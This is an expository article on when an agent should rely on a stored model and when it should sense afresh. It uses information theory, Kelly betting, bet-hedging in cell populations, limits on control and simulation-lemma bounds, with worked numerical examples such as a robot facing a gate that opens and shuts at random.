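# The costs of relying on stored models and of sensing in real time for agents in changing environments

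## Stored models, fresh observations and the measures that compare them

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a foraging animal or a program that books flights. It can base an action on a stored model, on sensing, or on both. A stored model is anything the agent kept from earlier experience and acts on without looking again, such as a map, a plan, a written note or the weights of a neural network (some authors write "cached model"). Sensing means obtaining a new observation of the present state of the world. An observation is current, or nearly so, but each one uses time, energy, bandwidth or actions. Consulting a stored model uses little of these, but the model goes out of date. Control engineers, economists, biologists and AI researchers have studied how far an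 agent should rely on each, mostly in separate literatures with different vocabularies.

### Agents, states and policies

Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives definitions that apply to most of these fields. At each time step the environment is in some state w, which the agent does not see. The agent receives an observation o with probability σ(o | w) and chooses an action a, and the environment then moves to state w′ with probability p(w′ | w, a). A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given what it has observed so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a practical agent keeps a memory that summarises the past. It needs one rule for updating the memory when an observation arrives and another for choosing an action based on it.

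Fox calls an agent without memory reactive and one with memory retentive. The best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best retentive one, although reactive programs that saw only the last four screen frames have played Atari games successfully. A retentive agent can also be described as reactive if its memory counts as part of the world, so that reading memory is a kind of sensing and writing to it a kind of action. On this view, a stored model is a sensor that always reports an earlier moment. Reading it is quick and takes few resources, but its main drawback is that the world may have changed since that moment.

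*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, from a policy, which chooses each action based on earlier actions and observations. Carrying out a plan without current observations of the thing being controlled is open-loop control, while closed-loop control uses those observations. A central-heating boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same hour whether the house is cold or already warm. Adding a thermostat makes it closed-loop. The timer needs fewer parts and is adequate where conditions hardly vary, but it cannot correct an error.

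Most agents use both a stored model and fresh observations. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that must cross a grid every day, around barriers, to reach food. The agent plans a path using a map it built on earlier days. It senses only the four cells next to it, and it replans when it finds a barrier that isn't on the map.

### A gate on the route

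Most of what follows uses a smaller example, in which a robot's route passes through a gate that is either open or shut. At each time step the gate changes state with probability 0.02, regardless of what it did before. It therefore changes once every fifty steps on average, and over a long period it is open half the time. The robot can check the gate, at a cost, or rely on what it last saw.

Suppose the robot saw for certain that the gate was open, and one step later its camera reports "shut". The gate may have changed. The stored model allows for this with its probability of 0.02 per step, so the model is still right and only the remembered state is out of date. Or the gate may no longer behave as the model describes. If somebody has fitted a motor, for example, the gate may now change with probability 0.2 per step. Correcting the remembered state is then not enough, because every forecast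 made from the old figure will be too confident. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was based on and those in which it is used. Finally, the gate may still be open and the camera wrong.

People often run these three together, and the arithmetic shows why that matters. Let the camera be right nine times in ten. If the gate changes with probability 0.02, the probability that it is now shut, given the report, is

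(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

so the gate is probably open and the camera probably wrong. Put 0.2 in place of 0.02 and the answer is 0.69. The verdict on a single reading depends on a law of change that the robot cannot observe directly.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, treat the same problem for animals and people learning about rewards. They call the speed at which the true value changes volatility, and the noise in each observation stochasticity. Both produce surprises, and they call for opposite responses. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity through noisy readings, makes this exact. After each reading, the estimate should move towards it by a fraction

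α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

of the gap between the two, where w here stands for the variance of the earlier estimate, v for volatility and s for stochasticity. With all three equal to 1, α is two thirds. Raise volatility to 4 and it becomes five sixths, since the old estimate has probably gone off. Raise stochasticity to 4 instead and it drops to one third, since the new reading is worth less. In their model, as with the motor on the gate, volatility can itself change, and the learner has to infer it.

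A single reading cannot distinguish volatility from observation noise, but a series can, because volatility makes successive readings resemble each other more and noise makes them resemble each other less. A learner who fails to detect one will attribute its effects to the other. Piray and Daw propose that people with anxiety mistake noise for change, though their evidence comes from simulations that reproduce earlier findings. *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability* illustrates the difference with a drive to work. Traffic makes the journey time vary from day to day, so it is sensible to average over many days. Road works that close the usual route change the average itself, so earlier journey times are no longer a good guide.

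### Staleness and ignorance

Information is stale if it was true when the agent stored it but no longer is, whereas an agent is ignorant of information it never had. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, use a bakery to explain estimation uncertainty. Someone who has eaten one croissant there has only a vague idea of how good the croissants are on average, and someone who has eaten ten has a much better idea. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more samples reduce it, whether they are old or new. When the bakery hires a new pastry chef, uncertainty rises again, and the old samples can now mislead because they came from the previous chef.

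A robot that has never visited the gate should give "open" a probability of one half. A robot with a dated note that the gate was open can do better for a while, but as the note ages, the robot's belief should return towards the long-run average. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025) models beliefs this way for a decision-maker who observes a two-state world only from time to time. Eventually the dated note is no more useful than having no note. An undated note that the robot keeps treating as certain can be worse than no note, because a robot that knows it is ignorant has a reason to look.

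A memory's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is stale. In one of Madani and colleagues' experiments, the food alternated daily between two corners of the grid, so the previous day's sighting was always wrong and the one from two days earlier was right. An agent that kept two days' memories needed 28 steps on average to reach the food, while an agent that kept only one day's memories needed 178.

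A change in the environment may make only part of a stored model outdated. If a yard's gate gets a new motor, for example, a robot can still use its map of the yard. Maity (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, considers environments in which only a few rewards or transition probabilities change between one deployment and the next. The old policy may fail after such a change, but an agent that starts learning from scratch discards its observations of everything that stayed the same.

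### Four measures

Comparing a stored model with a fresh observation requires a common unit. Information theory, which goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), uses the bit. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and less likely outcomes carry more.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome:

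H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

For a gate that is equally likely to be open or shut, this is 1 bit. For a gate that is open with probability 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

The entropy rate is the new uncertainty that a changing process produces per time step, given its past. For a process whose next state depends only on the present one, it is the conditional entropy H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ). Pinkard and Waller (2022) illustrate it in *A visual introduction to information theory* with an urn of marbles. The first marble is equally likely to be any of four colours, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. After that, the urn gives the previous colour again with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8, so each further draw adds only about 1.55 bits. The gate repeats its previous state far more often, and its entropy rate is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits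 per step. Remembering the gate is useful only because this rate is lower than the full bit of uncertainty about its state for somebody who knows nothing about it.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a state:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

When a robot considers a gate equally likely to be open or closed, an observation from a camera that is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits of information and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the robot was certain of the gate's state one step ago, the same camera provides only about 0.05 bits, because the robot's memory already holds most of what the picture could add. The number of bits does not generally measure how much an observation improves decisions, though for a gambler who reinvests all winnings, the bits convert directly into a rate of growth.

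KL divergence, also called relative entropy, applies when the model is wrong. It is the average extra loss, in bits per outcome, from predicting with distribution Q when outcomes in fact follow P:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

*A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) explains the divergence D(P||Q) through codes. An efficient code gives short words to likely outcomes, and D(P||Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P with a code based on Q. The average total is then H(P) + D(P||Q). *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) includes a proof that arithmetic coding, a practical method, comes within two bits of this total for a whole message. A better model would reduce the divergence, but no model, however fresh, can remove H(P).

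Take a corridor that a stored model gives as clear with probability 0.9, when in fact it is now clear only 60% of the time. The loss is

D(0.6||0.9) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.45 bits

With the numbers the other way round, so that the model has 0.6 and the truth is 0.9, the loss is

D(0.9||0.6) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *Evolving Distributions Under Local Motion* (2024) uses it to compare the actual positions of moving objects with a running hypothesis about them, and treats the asymmetry as natural because truth and hypothesis play different roles. In the corridor example, the more confident model has the larger loss because it gives blockages only a 10% chance, but they happen four times as often, and each one adds 3.3 bits to its loss.

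If Q is so confident that it gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite (*Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities*, 2015). A map that marks a gate as "open", with no allowance for doubt, gives probability zero to the gate being closed.

### What looking and remembering cost

The robot may have to leave its route to see the gate, and any actions it uses for looking are unavailable for the errand. The camera and motors use energy, and if the processor is elsewhere, sending the picture uses bandwidth. Recognizing from the pixels that the gate is shut takes processing. All of this takes time, during which the gate can move. Economists group these costs into fewer kinds. In Barilla's model, every look has a fixed cost, which is the same however much the decision-maker learns, and a variable cost, which rises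 with the certainty gained. For the robot, driving to a viewpoint would be a fixed cost, and studying the gate for longer through fog would be a variable one.

Storing a model also takes memory and computation, which Madani and colleagues measured for their map-keeping agent. On a 15-by-15 grid with fixed barriers and error-free movement, the agent held 309 observations by day 20 and typically planned once a day. When a tenth of the barriers moved every day and 2% of its steps went astray, it held 517 and planned five or six times a day. On a 25-by-25 grid, the same disturbances raised its stored observations from 545 to about 1,700 and its planning from once to ten times a day. To maintain its performance, the agent had to keep updating its map for as long as the barriers kept moving.

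The most important cost here is error. At that rate of change, a remembered barrier is still in place with probability 0.9 after one day and 0.81 after two. The agent has to learn these probabilities from its own experience, and its estimates were rough. After twenty days, in a few runs, its estimates for barriers seen the day before ranged from 0.76 to 1.0.

Some models explicitly include a penalty for memory. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a consumer who decides how accurately to remember past information and gives up some utility for accuracy, much as firms pay for cloud storage. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) adds penalties for memory use, computation, memory edits and new evidence to the task loss.

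*Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (Fox and Tishby, 2012) measures both memory and sensing in bits per step. The agent's world changes by itself, as the gate does. There are separate limits on how much information the agent carries over from its previous memory and how much it takes in through its senses. Some of the information it needs is available from either source, so it can choose what to remember and what to forget and observe again. In one simulation, the world had two states, stayed in the same state with probability 0.8 at each step, and gave a correct observation with probability 0.8. The agent could reach the same error rate with more memory and less sensing, or the reverse. Outside a simulation, a bit from memory and a bit from the senses rarely take the same effort to get. Remembering a bit may take almost no effort, while getting one from the camera may require a long detour.

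In Madani and colleagues' main comparison, an agent that smelled the direction of the food and remembered almost nothing took 200 steps a day on average. The map-keeping agent, without smell, took 80, and an agent with perfect current knowledge would have needed 15.5. Much of the map-keeper's gain did not require a lasting map, since an agent with smell and a record of visited cells that was wiped every night took 99. An agent with both smell and a map took 56. With larger grids and error-free movement, the map-keeper's advantage over the smelling agent grew to more than thirty to one, but it shrank as movement errors increased, and eventually the smelling agent did better. The comparison favours the map by not counting computation, and favours sensing by giving the smelling agent a sense of smell that is never wrong.

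Barilla proves that as a world becomes more volatile, the best frequency of checking rises in some ranges and falls in others, because there is more to learn but each thing learned goes out of date sooner. Faster change alone is therefore not enough to favour sensing. For the gate, as for any other stored fact, the question is at what rate of change, and with what burdens on the agent, looking again is better than relying on memory.

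## What an outdated model costs and what an observation is worth

An agent deciding whether to rely on memory or look again has to compare how much it loses by using an outdated model, how much it gains from an observation and how much it gives up to make one. In most tasks these amounts are in different units, such as late deliveries, bits and seconds. But in repeated betting, all three are changes in the growth rate of the gambler's capital, and the theory gives their exact values.

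### Growth in repeated betting

The theory goes back to Kelly, who in 1956 applied Shannon's work on communication to horse racing. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023) restate the model for biologists in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*. In every race, a gambler divides all of their capital among the horses. Horse x wins with probability p(x) and pays o(x) for every unit staked on it. If the gambler puts a fraction b(x) of the capital on x and x wins, the capital is multiplied by o(x)b(x).

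Because these factors multiply, their ordinary average is misleading. Lacoste and colleagues give the example of a population that either doubles or falls to a third, with equal probability. The average factor is 7/6, which suggests growth. But one doubling and one fall to a third leave two thirds of the population, so in the long run it almost certainly shrinks. What settles down over many races is the average logarithm of the factor. With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of doublings per race:

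W = Σ p(x) log₂(o(x)b(x))

Suppose the gambler divides the stakes according to a model Q, so that b(x) = Q(x). Writing Q(x) as p(x) × Q(x)/p(x) splits the sum into three parts:

W = Σ p(x) log₂ o(x) − H(P) − D(P||Q)

The remaining sum on the right is the growth rate of a gambler who always knows the winner in advance. The entropy H(P) is the reduction in growth from not knowing the winner, and D(P||Q) is the further reduction from using a wrong model. Growth is therefore highest when the stakes match the true probabilities, whatever the odds.

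Suppose the gambler bets every day on whether the corridor is clear, using a stored probability of 0.9 when the true one is 0.6. If a bookmaker pays double on either outcome, a gambler with perfect foresight doubles the capital every day, a growth rate of 1 bit. With the correct probability of 0.6, the rate is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03 bits. With the stored 0.9, the rate falls by another 0.45 bits to −0.42, and the capital shrinks by about a quarter a day.

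The bookmaker's odds imply a set of probabilities, R. If the odds are fair, meaning the bookmaker takes no cut, the growth rate is D(P||R) − D(P||Q), so the gambler makes money only if Q is closer to P than R is. Here the bookmaker treats both outcomes as equally likely, which makes D(P||R) 0.03 bits, while D(P||Q) for the stored model is 0.45 bits. The gambler would do better to ignore the stored model and bet half the money on each outcome, which at these odds neither gains nor loses.

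These are long-run results, and luck can hide them for some time. According to Lacoste and colleagues, fluctuations matter until the number of bets is well above (σ/W)², where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the factor. For the gambler with the correct probability of 0.6, that number is about a hundred. Economists such as Samuelson opposed using Kelly's rule in finance because of these fluctuations. Investors can reduce them by betting less than the full Kelly stake, but their capital then grows more slowly.

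### The same signal under a correct and an outdated prior

Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, apply the same mathematics to living populations. Individuals take the place of units of capital, and an individual's type is the bet it makes on the environment. The number of its offspring is the payout. Their formula also includes a signal Y, which arrives before each bet:

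growth = growth with perfect foresight − H(X) + I(X;Y) − D

Here D measures how far the response to the signal differs from the best response, which is to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and stake accordingly. D is zero for an agent with a correct model, so the signal raises growth by exactly its mutual information with the outcome. A camera that reports on the corridor every morning and is wrong one time in ten adds 0.51 bits a day to the growth of a gambler who knows that the corridor is clear 60% of the time.

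An agent with an outdated prior gains more from the same camera. Suppose it knows how reliable the camera is but still uses Q for the corridor. After a report y, it stakes according to Q(x|y) = p(y|x)Q(x)/Q(y) instead of Q(x). The odds cancel, and the average gain is

E[log₂ Q(x|y)/Q(x)] = E[log₂ p(y|x)/Q(y)]

= E[log₂ p(y|x)/P(y)] + E[log₂ P(y)/Q(y)]

= I(X;Y) + D(P_Y||Q_Y)

P_Y is the actual frequencies of the reports, and Q_Y is the frequencies that follow from the outdated prior. With a true probability of 0.6, the camera reports "clear" on 58% of days. An agent that believes the probability is 0.9 expects that report on 82% of days. The divergence between P_Y and Q_Y is 0.22 bits, so the camera is worth 0.74 bits to this agent.

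| Bits per day | Correct prior (0.6) | Outdated prior (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without the camera | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| Growth with the camera | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| What the camera is worth | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| What the agent would calculate from its own prior | 0.51 | 0.21 |

The agent with the outdated prior gains more from the camera, but its belief is still less accurate than the other agent's. When the camera reports "blocked", this agent considers the corridor equally likely to be clear or blocked, although the correct probability of a blockage is 0.86. An imperfect camera therefore makes up for only part of the divergence. A perfect one would make up for all of it and be worth 0.97 + 0.45 = 1.42 bits to this agent.

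The break-even cost follows directly. If looking lowers the growth rate by c bits, it pays whenever

c < I(X;Y) + D(P_Y||Q_Y)

A fee that takes a fraction φ of the capital before each bet lowers the growth rate of capital by log₂(1/(1 − φ)) bits per bet. The agent with the correct prior can therefore afford to pay up to 30% of its capital for each report, and the agent with the outdated prior up to 40%. At a fee of 35%, only the agent with the outdated prior should buy the report.

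The agent would probably refuse, however, because it can estimate the value of a signal only from its own model. With a prior of 0.9, it would calculate 0.21 bits and turn down any fee above 14%. An agent can also overestimate the value. If the stored probability is 0.6 and the true one is 0.9, the camera is worth 0.40 bits, but the agent calculates 0.51.

The gate shows how large this error can be. Suppose the robot learns the gate's true state after every step and assumes that the gate changes with probability 0.02. It calculates that a look through the camera before the next step is worth 0.05 bits. If somebody has fitted the motor and the gate now changes with probability 0.2, the look is worth 0.47 bits to a robot that still assumes 0.02, more than nine times as much. A robot that schedules its checks by its own forecasts will therefore check far too rarely after such a change.

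The derivation assumes that the agent knows the camera's error rate. If a gambler with the correct prior believes that the camera is wrong one time in a hundred rather than one in ten, the value of its reports falls from 0.51 to 0.30 bits. A gambler who considers the camera infallible bets everything on each report and goes bankrupt at the first false one. The agent with the outdated prior, however, gains slightly more if it believes the one-in-a-hundred error rate, 0.77 bits instead of 0.74. By luck, its excessive trust in the camera partly offsets its excessive trust in the outdated prior.

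### Sensing or diversifying

A population can contain a model of its environment that no individual member has. If some individuals suit one environment and some another, their proportions work like a gambler's stakes on those environments. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Lacoste and colleagues give the example of bacterial persistence, in which a few cells of a genetically identical population lie dormant and survive antibiotics that kill the rest. Some of these cells are dormant before any antibiotic arrives, so they can't all be responding to it.

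In a simple version, a dormant cell neither divides nor dies. A growing cell divides in two when there is no antibiotic and dies when there is. If antibiotics come in a fraction p of generations, with p below one half, the population grows fastest in the long run with a fraction 2p of its cells dormant. When antibiotics come in 5% of generations, for example, the best proportion is 10%. A population with no dormant cells would grow faster in most generations, but the first dose of antibiotic would wipe it out.

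If antibiotics become more common and appear in 20% of generations, the best proportion of dormant cells is 40%, which gives a growth rate of 0.28 bits per generation. A population that still keeps 10% dormant grows at only 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.20 bits equals D(0.2||0.05), as in betting. A perfect sensor would raise growth to 0.80 bits in either case, so it would be worth having even if maintaining it reduced growth by up to 0.52 bits per generation in the well-adapted population, or 0.72 in the population with the outdated proportions.

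Kardar (2007) comments on a model by Kussell and Leibler (2005) that compares the two strategies when environments last for many generations. In one strategy, cells switch type at random. The population always contains some cells of slower-growing types, which lowers its growth, but a few cells already suit the next environment. In the other, every cell has a sensor and switches to the right type after the environment changes. Making and running the sensor slows growth by an amount c at all times. Both populations also grow more slowly after each change until the right type has taken over.

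For random switching, the best rate of switching from one type to another matches the rate at which the environment makes the corresponding change. Suppose that every environment lasts for a time τ on average and that the right type outgrows all others by Δ. Sensing then beats the best random switching if

c < (1/τ) [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/h) + I_env]

where h is the rate at which cells with a sensor switch, and I_env is the entropy of which environment comes next, in natural logarithms.

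Suppose Δ and h are both 1 per hour and two environments alternate, so that I_env is zero. If each lasts 50 hours on average, a sensor is worth having if it slows growth by less than 0.07 per hour. If each lasts 500 hours, the limit is 0.012. The limit falls because the sensor slows growth all the time but helps only when the environment changes, and its benefit at each change increases only with the logarithm of τ. The limit is higher when the next environment is harder to predict. With five environments, each equally likely to follow any other, it rises from 0.07 to 0.10 at 50 hours. In Kardar's summary, random switching is better than switching in response to a sensor if the environment changes slowly or predictably enough.

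These limits apply to a population whose random switching suits its environment. Suppose its switching rate suits an environment that lasts 500 hours, but the environment begins to change every 50 hours. Kussell and Leibler's formulas then give an additional loss in growth rate of about 0.03 per hour. This raises the largest reduction in growth rate at which a sensor is still worthwhile from 0.07 to 0.10 per hour. As with the gambler, an outdated model makes observation more valuable. The formulas assume that each environment lasts long enough for the right type to take over, so they do not cover rapid fluctuations.

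### When a bit is worth more or less than a bit of growth

Rivoire and Leibler's formula depends on three assumptions: individuals inherit no information, they all receive the same signal, and only one type can survive in each environment. Rivoire and Leibler drop each assumption in turn.

With inheritance, the loss from uncertainty falls to the entropy rate. For the gate this is 0.14 bits per step instead of 1 bit, so remembering its last state is worth 0.86 bits per step. A signal is then worth only what it adds to that memory at the moment of choice. Mutual information between the full histories of signals and states would overstate this value, because it also counts what later signals reveal about earlier states, which comes too late to use. Engineers use the term directed information for the smaller quantity that excludes this late information.

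Mistakes reduce growth less when several types can survive in the same environment. In bacterial persistence, for example, dormant cells survive in every environment. When antibiotics come in 5% of generations, the entropy of the environment is 0.29 bits, but perfect foresight would raise growth by only 0.24 bits. Rivoire and Leibler prove that in such cases the cost of uncertainty is at most the entropy, and the value of a shared signal is at most the mutual information. Both can be far below these limits. A description of the environment that includes the positions of distant stars has a very high entropy, but a cell would gain nothing by observing the stars.

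The growth gained per bit of information also need not be constant. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) model a population in two alternating environments. They measure fitness as the average growth rate over time and compare it with that of a population whose types are independent of the environment. In the symmetric case, 0.19 bits of information about the environment are enough for half of the greatest possible gain, and 0.53 bits for 80%. The remaining 0.47 bits add only the last 20%. Other measures of loss relate to information differently.

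A signal can also be worth more than its mutual information with the environment. One example is a population in which cells of the right type double and all others die, and the environment favours one type with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Each reading is wrong one time in ten. If all the cells share a single reading, it is worth 0.51 bits, as for the gambler. If each cell takes its own reading and acts on it, nine tenths of the cells are right in every generation, and the population grows at log₂(2 × 0.9), or 0.85 bits per generation. Without sensing it would grow at 0.03 bits per generation, so the readings are worth 0.82 bits, although each cell receives only 0.51 bits of information.

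The extra value comes from selection. A false shared reading misleads all the cells at once, whereas false individual readings kill a tenth of them and leave the rest to multiply. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, prove that individual sensing is on average at least as good as shared sensing of the same accuracy. The gain is a KL divergence between the distribution of signals that the sensors produce and the distribution found by tracing the survivors' ancestry backwards. In individual simulations, though, populations with a shared signal sometimes did better because the signal happened to be right.

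Individual sensing can also make the prior unnecessary. In Rivoire and Leibler's two-state example, the best rule at low error rates is for each cell to act as if its sensor were perfectly reliable. For the population above, this is true as long as the error rate is below the probability of the rarer environment. An outdated prior then does no harm, because the cells do not use it. A single robot cannot copy this rule, because when its camera is wrong, no better-informed robots can make up for the mistake.

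In *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments*, Cheong, Tan and colleagues (2016) describe a model in which evolution favours less accurate sensors. Their organisms live in two places, one good and one bad. In each generation, an organism moves if its sensor indicates that it is in the bad place. The two places then swap conditions with probability p, and the organisms breed or die where they are. If p is above one half, an organism that has just reached the good place will usually be in the bad one when it breeds, so organisms with better sensors do worse. This happens because they follow a fixed rule that suits a world in which conditions usually last. An organism that knew p could stay when its sensor indicates the bad place and move when it indicates the good one. It would then benefit from accuracy, so the result is consistent with the principle that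 a correct model makes information valuable.

In simulations with sensors that were right 60%, 65% or 70% of the time, average accuracy also fell when p was between about 0.485 and 0.5. Yet in this range the expected number of organisms was growing fastest for the best sensors. Cheong and colleagues call this a paradox, but Kelly's logarithm explains it. The number of organisms with a given sensor changes by a factor of 1 + a if the places do not swap and 1 − a if they do, and a is larger for more accurate sensors. The long-run growth rate is

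(1 − p) log(1 + a) + p log(1 − a)

which is highest at a = 1 − 2p. When p is close to one half, this is close to zero, and an organism with a good sensor is in effect staking too much on a nearly even bet. The expected number still rises because a few very lucky runs dominate the average.

### What observation adds to control

Gamblers and cells respond to an environment they do not change, whereas a controller acts on the system itself. One measure of a controller's success is how much entropy it removes from the system. If a gate is equally likely to be open or shut and the controller always leaves it shut, it has removed one bit. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit more than it could without observing.

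Whether a robot needs to observe depends on the actions available to it. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be open or shut, so its state has one bit of entropy. If a button shuts the gate from either state, the robot can press it blindly and remove the whole bit. If the button only reverses the gate's state, pressing it blindly removes nothing, because the two states remain equally likely. With a perfect camera, the robot can press the reversing button only when the gate is open, which removes the whole bit. If the camera is wrong one time in ten, the same strategy leaves the gate shut with probability 0.9. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the robot has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the camera's reading and the gate's initial state.

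Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, state the limit more precisely. Let X be the initial state and C the state of the controller after it has observed X. Then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open^max is the most that any single action can remove without observation, from any starting distribution.

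The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones, one for each possible observation. Once the controller has observed c, it applies a fixed action to a system whose remaining entropy is H(X|c), and that action can remove at most ΔH_open^max. The average final entropy is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max, and it cannot be lower for someone who does not know what the controller observed. Since the initial entropy was H(X), and H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C), the controller can reduce the entropy by at most ΔH_open^max + I(X;C).

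In a game with five-bit strings, some of the bits a player observes can be more useful than others. A computer picks one of the 32 strings at random, and the player may see some of its bits before entering a string. If the two strings match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, the output is the computer's string. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

| Bits the player sees | Lowest entropy reached by guessing the unseen bits as 1s |
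|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first bit removes less than 0.1 bits of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.83. This is the reverse of the diminishing returns in Chatterjee and colleagues' populations. The theorem limits the total reduction but doesn't determine how much each successive bit contributes. It also doesn't guarantee any benefit, since a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each one wastes the information.

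The phrase "from any starting distribution" is also essential. Suppose the computer picks 00000 half the time, and 01111 and 11111 a quarter of the time each. If the string is 01111 or 11111, the player receives a hint that names it. If the string is 00000, the hint names one of the other two at random. By entering the string in the hint, the player always gets the output 00000 and removes all 1.5 bits of entropy. The best blind choice leaves 0.81 bits. With the hint, the player therefore removes 0.81 bits more than with the best blind choice, although the hint carries only 0.5 bits of information. This is consistent with the theorem because blind play can remove a full bit from a more favourable start, in which the string is either 00000 or one known alternative with equal probability. The limit is therefore 1 + 0.5 bits, which the player reaches exactly. The difference between closed-loop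 control and the best blind action from the same starting point can thus exceed the information gathered.

The theorem also applies to stored information, because C can be a note about an earlier state. If the gate changes with probability 0.02 per step, a note that was correct when the robot made it shares 0.86 bits with the gate's state after one step, 0.35 bits after ten and about 0.01 after fifty. A robot with the reversing button and a ten-step-old note can therefore remove at most 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the gate, compared with 0.53 for a robot that uses the unreliable camera.

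## How divergence between model and world lowers performance

In repeated betting, each bit of divergence between a stored model and the world reduces growth by exactly one bit. In most other tasks, the divergence gives only an upper limit on the lost reward. Researchers calculate this limit by converting the divergence into a difference between probabilities, then into an error in expected value at one step, and then adding up the errors over the whole task.

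### From divergence to lost reward

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the corridor with a stored probability of 0.9 and a true one of 0.6, the distance is 0.3. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance by the divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P||Q) / 2)

Here D is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the corridor's 0.45 bits are 0.31 nats, and the inequality gives a limit of 0.39. The inequality is nearly exact when the model gives two outcomes equal probability, and looser when one of them is rare.

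If a reward lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most the distributions' total variation distance. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) combines the two steps in one lemma, which bounds the rise in a classifier's expected loss by √(D/2) when the classifier moves to new environments.

In a task with many steps, later rewards usually count for less. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The value of a state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, starting from that state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

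Suppose the model diverges from the world by 0.01 nats at every step. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most 0.071. The next state's value lies between 0 and 100, so the model's forecast of it can be wrong by up to 7.1, or 7.0 after discounting. The same error can recur at every later step, and the discounted sum multiplies it by 100, which gives 700. This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. For a fixed policy and known rewards, the model's value V̂ differs from the true value V by

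|V − V̂| ≤ γt / (1 − γ)²

where t is the largest total variation distance at any step. But no error can exceed 100, so a limit of 700 is useless. The limit falls below 100 only when the divergence is below about 0.0002 nats per step. For a gate that the model expects to change with probability 0.02 per step, a true probability of 0.023 is already enough to exceed that.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the lemma is so loose. It lets the model misplace a further share t of the probability at every step, until the misplaced probability adds up to more than 1. They track the overlap between the predicted and actual distributions of states instead. At least a fraction 1 − t of the overlap survives each step, so it shrinks towards zero but never passes it. Their limit is

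1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − t))

| Divergence per step (nats) | Largest t | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 700 | 87.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 221 | 69 |
| 0.0002 | 0.010 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 22 | 18 |

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller limit is possible for a given t. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model gives a probability t per step of falling into a state with no reward. The error acts like a lower discount factor. When t is 0.071, it shortens the model's effective horizon from 100 steps to 12.5.

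These limits apply to the value of a fixed policy. An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy the agent chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. At 0.01 nats, this doubles the limit from 87.5 to 175, which is again more than 100.

Losses can be large even when the divergence is small. Suppose a robot's model assigns a 1% chance per step to getting through a wall, beyond which the robot would receive a reward of 1 per step forever. In reality, the wall is impassable. The divergence is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Under the model, waiting at the wall is worth about 50, so the robot waits there instead of doing work that yields 0.4 per step and is worth 40. It receives no reward for as long as it keeps the model.

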